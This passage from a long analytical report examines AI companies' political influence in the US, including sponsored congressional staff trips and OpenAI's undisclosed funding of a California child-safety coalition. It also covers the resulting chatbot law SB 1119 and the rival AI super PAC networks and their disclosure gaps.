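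Bullock describes the draft as the product of "months of intense negotiation". Obernolte had backed a broader ban on state AI laws in 2025 and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. The preemption clause therefore has an obvious origin that predates the trip, although earlier industry lobbying may have contributed to it. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to support the bill. Some of the bill's transparency rules come almost word for word from a California law.

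Shaw's headline also calls the travellers "staffers drafting" the bill. No one on the attendance list worked for the six members who released it. The institute had invited aides to three of the six, including Obernolte, but those aides didn't go. Committee counsels sometimes help members draft bills, so the list doesn't rule out that a traveller worked on this one.

The draft's contents aren't clear evidence of industry influence either. According to Shaw, the trade association and its members wanted voluntary safety standards. The draft would require outside audits of large developers and fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules. Trahan accepted preemption in exchange for rules of this kind, which would explain why the draft contains some things the companies wanted and some they didn't.

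Timing alone is not enough to show influence, and critics' campaigns would look just as suspicious if it were. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, began running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption in the same week that Trahan released the draft, but that does not mean the advertisements produced the bill's audit requirements.

Ten companies had access to influential aides just before a major bill appeared, but the timing does not show that they changed it. Any effect of the trip on legislation would more likely appear in later versions, because the bill's sponsors released the draft to collect comments. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which he and his co-sponsors had drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The act kept the draft's independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance,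 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

If a clause changed between the two texts in the way the hosts wanted, that would be a reason to look further. Because the same companies also lobby Congress all year, linking the change to Austin would take more specific evidence, such as an aide's email citing a briefing there. So far there has been no effect on law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

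### Google's sponsorship of AI 101

In 2024 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, announced AI 101, a course for House and Senate staff. It was mainly for aides who didn't work directly on AI legislation, and combined workshops with a website of research and polls. The workshops had four parts, beginning with the basics of the technology. The center planned to use questions from the first session to guide the later ones.

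Google was the lead sponsor of the Bipartisan Policy Center's "AI 101" course for Congress, and Carnegie Mellon University was among the academic institutions that gave guidance. Tom Romanoff, who ran the centre's technology project, said Google had no role in writing the curriculum and that the centre maintained "fierce independence" from its funders. But The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed 'AI 101' for Congress* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sat on a council that advises the centre's president. Walker praised the course as a way to help spread AI's benefits.

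Romanoff's statement covers direct control over the text, but not what a think tank might leave out to keep a large donor, such as a session on whether Google's market power needs new rules. Checking for that would require the slides, the speaker list and the terms of the grant. Google's role was public from the start, but outsiders can examine much less of what it paid for than they can of the Austin trip. A workshop in Washington involves no flights or hotels, so it produces none of the travel filings that record the Austin trip's agenda, attendance and costs.

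### Stanford's boot camp

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has run a three-day Congressional Boot Camp on AI each summer since 2022, with the latest scheduled for 10–12 August 2026. The institute pays for aides' flights, lodging, meals and local transport, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). Aides apply for places. The institute wants permanent mid-level or senior staff and doesn't accept fellows.

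Travel filings compiled by LegiStorm show that the course attracts both parties about equally:

| Year | Aides | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| 2023 | 32 | 16 | 15 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 |

In 2023, university faculty and graduate students taught congressional aides about subjects from neural networks to the Chinese military. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Meta's chief ethicist also spoke, according to Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI*. The aides took part in a simulated crisis over Taiwan.

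Stanford has industry ties too. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, funds one of the institute's research grant programmes, and its founding co-director, Fei-Fei Li, also co-founded the AI company World Labs. The institute says it complies diligently with congressional ethics rules, but those rules are particularly lenient towards universities. Even so, Stanford's professors can criticise an AI company without risking their jobs, which few speakers in Austin could.

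### What contact with business groups does to staff

Trips could matter even if they don't change the text of legislation, because they could affect what aides believe voters want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked 101 senior congressional aides in 2016 to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies, including background checks for gun buyers, limits on carbon emissions and a higher minimum wage. They compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each state or district, based on a large national survey.

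The aides often badly misjudged their constituents' opinions. About nine in ten underestimated support for background checks. The average aide thought that only a minority of constituents wanted limits on carbon emissions, when a majority did. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had less accurate views of public opinion.

That last result is a correlation, and aides who already misread their constituents might prefer to talk to business groups. Only about a tenth of those invited took the survey, and none of the five policies concerned AI. But a similar risk is plausible for the Austin group, who spent three days hearing companies' views on AI and almost no time hearing anyone else's.

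Researchers have tested the effects of sponsored travel more directly in medicine. James Orlowski and Leon Wateska (1992) tracked a hospital's use of two drugs before and after the manufacturers flew some of its doctors to resorts for all-expenses-paid conferences. Average use rose from 81 to 272 units for one drug and from 34 to 87 for the other. Use at comparable hospitals didn't follow the same pattern. Most of the doctors had believed the trips wouldn't influence them.

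The study was small, the travellers weren't chosen at random, and the doctors may have learned something useful about the drugs. An aide also has less control over a law than a doctor has over a prescription. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on aides' assurances that a trip didn't affect their judgment.

When a course has more applicants than places, the organiser could measure its effect properly by choosing among qualified applicants by lottery. A few months later, the organiser could ask both those admitted and those turned away about AI policy and about their constituents' views. Any consistent difference between the two groups would probably come from the course.

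### What would make a course balanced

A balanced course needs speakers who disagree about the policy questions it covers. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) reports that watchdog groups are typically missing from the agendas of sponsored trips. Adding a single critic to a list of 30 executives wouldn't do much. Pairing speakers on the same question would be better. For example, a state attorney general could answer a company's case for preemption, and a warehouse worker could join the tour of Amazon's robots. The same standard applies to AI safety groups, since a course on extinction risk taught only by people who want a pause would be as one-sided as the Los Angeles trip.

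Publishing slides, readings and recordings would let people who weren't invited correct mistakes and notice omissions. The organiser should also name its large donors, publish its grant terms, and give sponsors no say over topics, speakers or invitations.

| Programme | Range of speakers | What the public can see | Sponsors' influence on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative Future Collective | Varied in San Francisco, only companies in Los Angeles | Agendas and costs in travel filings | Most advisers were corporate lobbyists; their role in choosing speakers is unclear |
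| ITI Institute | Mostly companies, with four academics | Agenda, invitees and costs in travel filings | A trade association's own nonprofit chose the programme |
| AI 101 | Academic guidance on the curriculum | Website with research and polls | None from Google, according to the organiser |
| Stanford boot camp | Academics, companies and civil society groups | Travel filings and some recorded sessions | University runs the course; donors' role is unclear |

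Stanford comes closest to meeting these standards, and could improve by naming whoever pays for the boot camp. A factory tour can still teach an aide what a lecture can't, such as how much equipment a chip plant needs. The simplest way to fix the Austin trip would have been to keep several of the tours and give half of the remaining time to people who disagree with the hosts about what the law should be.

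## The child-safety coalition that OpenAI paid for

When the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups for endorsements in early 2026, several reportedly didn't know that OpenAI had set up the coalition and was paying for it. The coalition was promoting rules on how chatbots treat children that would have applied to OpenAI's own ChatGPT.

### From a veto to a joint ballot measure

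In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, sponsored AB 1064, a California bill on companion chatbots, which can sustain a personal relationship with a user. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors any such chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

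About a week later, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure so that voters could pass the rules themselves. It reused much of the vetoed bill and in some ways went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI responded with its own measure.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in the headline of its press release, and Bloomberg Government published *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) the same day. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, more than three times what it had spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

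It is less clear whose measure it was. According to the press release, Common Sense Media wrote it. But the merged text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), is formally an amendment to an initiative that the same Sacramento law firm filed on 5 December. Common Sense Media's own measure dated from October, so the December one was almost certainly OpenAI's. Common Sense Media may still have written most of the new wording. OpenAI later claimed credit too, citing its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" in a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026).

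### The emails and the withdrawals

Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political committee on 8 January, the day before the merger became public, according to Mysterium VPN, a software company that summarized the San Francisco Standard's reporting. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and didn't name OpenAI.

Common Sense Media met critics of the measure that month, and the partners then put it on hold to negotiate with legislators. The coalition kept going, made its public debut on 17 March, and asked groups, including some it had already approached, to endorse a list of policy priorities. The groups' names made the coalition look like a movement of parents and advocates, though the groups probably weren't tricked into backing rules they opposed, because the priorities were vague and not very controversial.

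The San Francisco Standard revealed the arrangement on 1 April. It described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard didn't name, spoke of "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but stopped short of calling them lies. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that at least two groups withdrew. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out about OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. He didn't want OpenAI "to write their own rules for how they interact with children".

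OpenAI funded the coalition that wanted the nonprofits' endorsements, and there is no sign that any of the deceived groups took its money. Wilkins's headline says that OpenAI had secretly funded the nonprofits' work, but his article doesn't support this.

### What the state filing revealed

OpenAI had told the state about its role before the first emails went out. California requires a limited liability company that sponsors a political committee to name its owners. OpenAI did so in its *Statement of Members* (2026), which Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, signed on 22 January. The form gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety", but the full name did not fit and is cut off partway through the next word.

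This form showed that OpenAI was a sponsor, but the groups would have had to look up the committee in state records to find it. They had little reason to look, because the email mentioned only Common Sense Media, a well-known nonprofit. The coalition also left the second half of its registered name, which identified OpenAI, off its public materials.

Even the form doesn't show how much OpenAI gave the coalition. Its purpose is to show who owns OpenAI, so it traces the company's ownership up to Microsoft. Because the registered name also refers to child-safety sponsors, a reader could easily assume that several organisations were sharing the cost.

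| Where OpenAI's role could have appeared | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Press release, 9 January | OpenAI supported the ballot measure |
| State filing, signed 22 January | OpenAI was a sponsor of the coalition |
| Emails to child-safety groups, February | Nothing about OpenAI; named Common Sense Media as sponsor |
| Coalition's home page and membership page | Nothing about OpenAI |
| NBC Bay Area's report | OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition |

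The last entry comes from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. A viewer would have concluded that OpenAI had joined an existing coalition.

OpenAI's support for the ballot measure was public, and its sponsorship of the coalition was on record with the state. The coalition didn't tell the groups it approached, or visitors to its website, that OpenAI had founded it and paid for everything. Someone who had followed the January news might have guessed, since the coalition and the measure had nearly the same name. But the coalition could have disclosed its funder by adding one sentence to each email. OpenAI didn't respond to Gizmodo's request for comment before publication.

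### What the measure required

The measure covered chatbots such as ChatGPT. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children every year, offer parental controls and pay for independent audits. It would also have banned targeted advertising to children and the sale of children's data without parents' consent.

Critics objected most to how the measure defined harm and who could enforce it. The measure limited "severe harm" to significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The duty to assess and reduce risks depended on this definition, so a company could have left a chatbot's effects on a child's mental health out of its assessment unless they might lead to such an injury. Separate clauses did cover eating disorders, sexual content and emotional dependence.

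Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. Families couldn't have sued a company just for breaching those duties. They would have kept the right to sue over breaches of a narrower 2025 chatbot law, and individual families could still have sued for actual harm under other state laws, but the clause that preserved other lawsuits didn't protect class actions.

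Suppose a chatbot's crisis safeguards failed and a child was hurt. Under the measure, the parents could have sued for negligence, but they would have had to show that the company was careless by ordinary legal standards. If the measure had let them sue over its new duties, they could instead have pointed to the specific safeguard that the law required and the company had failed to maintain.

The measure would have let a company treat its software's estimate of a user's age as the real age unless it actually knew the estimate was wrong. If ChatGPT classified a 15-year-old as an adult, OpenAI could have treated the child as one. A separate California law, which takes effect in 2027, requires app developers to rely mainly on an age range that parents set on the child's device. The measure would have made using that age range optional.

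Gizmodo suspects another motive for the age checks, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that sells age verification. The measure's text gives this suspicion little support, since a chatbot company could have met the requirement with its own software or a signal from the user's device, without buying anything from Altman's other business. OpenAI would have benefited more from the measure matching what it was already doing, such as age prediction and parental controls.

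### The objections and the defence

Two California groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws, CITED and Tech Oversight California, sent legislators a letter opposing the measure as its backers prepared to collect the 546,651 signatures it needed. The groups warned that it would exempt AI companies from the state's existing consumer protections. That warning was overstated, at least for individual families, because the measure explicitly preserved their claims under other state laws.

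CITED's director, John Bennett, also complained that Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out advocates who had worked with him on earlier bills. Bennett was puzzled by the tactics too. He told KQED that advocates usually propose something very strong and then bargain with legislators, in an interview included in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

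Bennett's most practical objection was that the legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house to change the measure. This was more flexible than the default under California's constitution, which would have required another public vote, but the measure would still have been much harder to amend than an ordinary law. That is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

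A larger coalition wrote to OpenAI on 18 March and asked it to withdraw the initiative completely, not just pause it. The coalition pointed out that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and wrote that "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, objected that the protections were too narrow and families' ability to sue was too limited. EPIC had its own model chatbot bill to promote, but its description of the limits on lawsuits is broadly accurate.

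Common Sense Media argued that two competing measures would have confused voters, and that the merged one was the strongest of its kind in the country. Steyer said he would use any political tool that got most of what he wanted for children. That is reasonable, since Newsom had just vetoed the strict version and a ballot fight against a company with $10 million to spend could have ended with nothing. But it doesn't resolve the specific objections, which Common Sense Media didn't directly address when KQED asked about them.

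OpenAI has stressed that teenagers should have strong protections without losing access to AI. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presents the company's work on the measure as part of a longer effort that includes parental controls and rules against romantic conversations with minors. OpenAI may be sincere, but it also had an obvious commercial interest in avoiding a different bill that might shut minors out of ChatGPT.

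### The law that replaced the measure

The measure never reached voters. Legislators addressed the subject in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

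| | Ballot measure, January 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that companies must assess | Significant physical injury | Physical, financial and severe emotional harm, serious privacy intrusions and illegal discrimination |
| Age checks | Company's own estimate, or a signal from the device or app store | Mainly a signal from the device or app store, unless the company treats all users as children |
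| Families' right to sue over the new duties | No | Yes, if the child suffers actual harm |
| Time limits | Parents may set them | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| When a child seems at risk | Company alerts a parent whose account is linked, with some exceptions | Company alerts a linked parent or gives the child direct access to a crisis line |
| Audit reports | All go to the attorney general | Attorney general can request them "for cause" |

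The critics won on lawsuits and emotional harm, the two points they had pressed hardest, but the law is weaker than OpenAI's measure in the last two rows of the table. News coverage has tended to miss this. For example, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them offer a crisis line instead unless the child has already come to serious harm.

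OpenAI influenced the law, at least indirectly. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill and a parallel one "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative", including its risk assessments and audits. The committee has no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's role, since its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote the vetoed bill. Legislators changed much of the initiative's text, but they started from one that OpenAI had helped to shape. This is agenda-setting, the form of influence that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews.

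One later change also suited OpenAI. The 1 July version of the bill would have required chatbots to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The final version drops this rule. It still requires long-term memory to be off by default, but apparently lets companies leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". That is a reason to look at what OpenAI told legislators over the summer, though schools and other companies could have asked for the same thing.

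The coalition isn't on the committee's July list of supporters, and neither is OpenAI, which announced its support at the end of August. Its letter lists seven kinds of provision it supports, and families' right to sue is not among them.

### Common Sense Media's independence

Common Sense Media was on the July list of supporters. Within six months, it had defended a measure that kept families from suing over the new duties and then backed a bill that let them sue. Most likely, it always preferred the stronger rule and gave it up in January to get OpenAI's agreement. But nobody has published a record of the negotiations, and Common Sense Media may instead have concluded after the veto that a milder proposal was more likely to succeed.

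Either way, a legislator who saw only the January measure could have mistaken a compromise with OpenAI for Common Sense Media's own view of what children need. The children's group wrote its October initiative without OpenAI, so that text is a better guide to its view. Comparing the two would show fairly precisely what the group conceded.

Common Sense Media also has a conflict of interest in the ratings that parents rely on, because it receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). But on 7 October 2026, four weeks after Newsom signed the law, it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". It reported that alerts to parents and support for teenagers in crisis often failed, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it was safe. OpenAI replied that most of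 the tests may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If the tests were flawed, the error harmed one of Common Sense Media's own funders. OpenAI would also have lost its teenage users if it had followed the recommendation. Newsom had cited that outcome as his reason for vetoing AB 1064 a year earlier.

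## Rival political networks and the dispute over who funds the critics

While OpenAI's coalition was recruiting child-safety groups in California, two much larger networks were spending on the 2026 congressional elections. One, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from OpenAI's president, a venture capital firm and that firm's founders. Anthropic is the largest known donor to the other, Public First Action. Critics accuse each network of acting for a company, and groups that spend nothing on elections have faced similar accusations.

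### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. The group wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

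Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action later that year to counter it. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift of $20 million in February, it listed policies it wanted the group to promote, including more transparency from frontier AI companies, limits on exports of AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both networks say they want a federal law, but Public First Action opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards.

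| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the parent | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) |
| Arm for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Largest known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Announced fundraising | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026, before Anthropic's second $20 million |
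| Spending on 2026 primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |

The $140 million reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) is the network's own figure and includes its affiliates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes $125 million to the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders alone. Much less seems to have reached the main super PAC. It had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June, according to Inc. (2026), and had paid out about $52 million by early November, according to Koltai. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the election. Those three figures are consistent with each other, but not with the super PAC having received $125 million. The larger totals may include pledges or money for the network's nonprofit arm.

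Public First Action says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for the group, which would bring the total to more than $100 million and make Anthropic's share at most 40%.

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million of that on primaries, and Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. The rest came from Public First Action's general election spending and from other groups.

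### Advertisements that rarely mention AI

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates. Because each network has a separate arm for each party, it can tell Democrats and Republicans opposite things. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's arms did the same in Texas, where one backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the other backed the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these advertisements mentions AI.

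The Gober advertisement cost about $372,000 to air, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It came closest to AI policy in a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

In polls, voters in both parties say they distrust AI, so the networks have a reason to advertise on other issues. A voter who saw one of these advertisements could not have known that somebody had paid for it because of AI policy, but Gober could easily find out who had helped him. If this kind of spending affects AI policy, it is probably more because politicians hope for the networks' support or fear their opposition than because voters change their minds about AI.

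### What each network hides

A super PAC has to name its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the filing lists only the nonprofit. Suppose an investor gives $1 million to Think Big. Her name appears in the super PAC's filing. If she instead gives it to Public First Action, which passes it to Jobs and Democracy, Jobs and Democracy's filing lists Public First Action as the donor.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for sending at least $5.5 million to super PACs this way. Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor at the time, but it had barred the group from spending its gift on elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. The filings Koltai cites show that the total has since grown to $24.3 million, with $15.4 million going to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values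 and $1 million to a third committee, Public First PAC. If the group has kept to Anthropic's terms, none of this money came from Anthropic, and the public doesn't know who gave it.

Public First Action told Transformer that it has a general policy of not commenting on donors. Its spokesman said the group was speaking up for Americans who want AI safeguards, in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That doesn't answer the criticism. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs and so is named as a donor, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common and legal, but it looks bad for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue.

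Anthropic's ban on election spending also achieves less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can move all of its original money into elections and still spend twice as much on education as it had planned. Outsiders cannot tell whether Public First Action did anything like this.

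Some people at Anthropic make political donations openly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Transformer found that the alignment researcher Jan Leike was a named donor to the network's super PACs. Anthropic has also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee funded by employees, who may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

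Leading the Future is more open about who funds its election work because its donors give directly to the super PAC, but its disclosures still have gaps. Transformer reports that the AI search company Perplexity, which is barred from spending money on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Campaign filings normally show which firms made and placed the advertisements, but here they show only the new companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

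### Build American AI

Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for the federal rules the network wants. Because that money comes from the super PAC, the public can see who originally gave it. According to Transformer, Build American AI "almost certainly" has undisclosed donors too.

Its methods have drawn more criticism than its funding. The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is writing a book critical of the AI industry, has collected several reports about them. In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers, including Lorenz herself, deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" against critics of the industry.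 Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that appeared to be on opposite sides. One mocked "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear AI catastrophe. The other posed as a doomer and posted a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy, which does not deny the connection.

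The fake doomer is harder to defend than anything else either network has done. Hiding a donor keeps readers from judging a speaker's motives, but inventing an extremist misleads them about what the other side believes, and publishing a complete donor list wouldn't fix that.

### Whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI denies any corporate tie to the network. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It said the Brockmans' donations were personal, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". OpenAI also condemned astroturfing in the post, two months after the press revealed that it was paying for the child-safety coalition in California.

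The strongest evidence against this account concerns Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. According to Obsolete, the Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in early conversations with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs about the need for industry-friendly policies. WIRED later reported that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane says he isn't involved in its daily work or decisions and hasn't given it feedback since the launch. OpenAI discussed Brockman's role in its June post but didn't mention Lehane's.

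Brockman has told WIRED that his political donations serve OpenAI's mission, which makes it harder to treat them as a private matter. In June, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied being a funder.

Leamer ought to know who pays his organisation, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, as people in Washington seem to do. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, says congressional offices routinely talk about what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Build American AI could settle the question by naming its donors.

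Senior people at OpenAI helped start Leading the Future and provided much of its funding, and some of this became public only through the press. Nobody has shown that the company itself gave money. OpenAI and the network also sometimes differ on policy. OpenAI endorsed California's chatbot law in August, while Leading the Future generally wants federal rules to replace state ones. Many of OpenAI's staff support the network's opponents. People who listed the company as their employer gave about $220,000 to three candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Inc.

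Still, Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted in Obsolete, points out that a company can disown an executive's "personal" donations or take credit for them, depending on which is more useful at the time.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has also accused others of hiding their funders. In 2025, several small groups opposed its plan to move towards a for-profit structure. OpenAI responded with subpoenas and complaints against Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, then identified as an OpenAI attorney, said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and to know whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors.

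The question was legitimate because Encode had filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Musk owns a competitor. If he had secretly paid for the brief, the court and the public would have wanted to know.

But OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were weak in at least one case. The chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible link to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

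The groups denied having ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group respected OpenAI and wanted the company's mission to succeed. Encode's lobbying is fairly consistent with the denial, since it campaigned for a 2025 California transparency law that covers Musk's xAI and Meta as well as OpenAI. A full list of donors would be better evidence than a denial, though a small charity might reasonably hesitate to give that list to a company that was subpoenaing its critics.

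It is unclear how much information the groups had to hand over. OpenAI is not known to have found a payment to them from either competitor. If there was no payment, there was no undisclosed financial tie to object to, and the competitors' money could not have influenced the groups' positions.

The choice of a subpoena also matters because even a group with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a legal demand, and other critics may decide to keep quiet. OpenAI could have published its questions instead and let readers judge the groups' answers or their failure to answer. O'Leary's demand for transparency is also less convincing now, since she later signed the state filing for the California coalition, which left OpenAI's name out of its emails.

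### The charge that safety groups serve Anthropic

The most common accusation against AI safety groups is that they work for Anthropic. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a version of it in October 2025, when he accused the company of spreading fear to capture regulation at the expense of start-ups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner in September 2026, extended the accusation to organisations that warn about AI's harms. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's supporters to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". The accusation is useful to these supporters, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it.

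Anthropic responds that the policies it supports would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also says that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models, which partly answers the complaint about start-ups. These are fair points, but some of the policies would also help Anthropic commercially. Tighter limits on chip exports, for example, would hold back its Chinese competitors.

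Public First Action is the clearest case of a direct tie. Anthropic publicly announced both of its gifts to the group. The founders had set up the group to oppose Leading the Future before the first gift, so Anthropic most likely chose it because the two already agreed.

In February, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency and targeted rules. By July, it said that transparency alone was not enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. The accusation would look much stronger if Public First Action's demands changed in the same way soon after the second gift, with no new event to explain the change.

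For most other safety groups, whether Crozier's headline is true depends on what "allies" means. Many have backers who are allies in the loose sense that they own Anthropic shares or used to work with its leaders, though disclosure varies a lot. There is very little evidence that the groups' backers are acting on the company's behalf.

Transformer, for example, has only a distant and disclosed tie to Anthropic, through Coefficient Giving, but it accused Public First Action of hiding its donors while Anthropic was that group's only known backer. That accusation and the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic would make little sense if the two organizations took instructions from the company. They don't show whether donors have shaped the field by choosing whom to fund.

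### Whether the spending changed elections

Most of the candidates each network backed in the primaries won. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won, one lost and two had yet to face voters. All but one of the candidates Public First Action had backed in its 11 races won.

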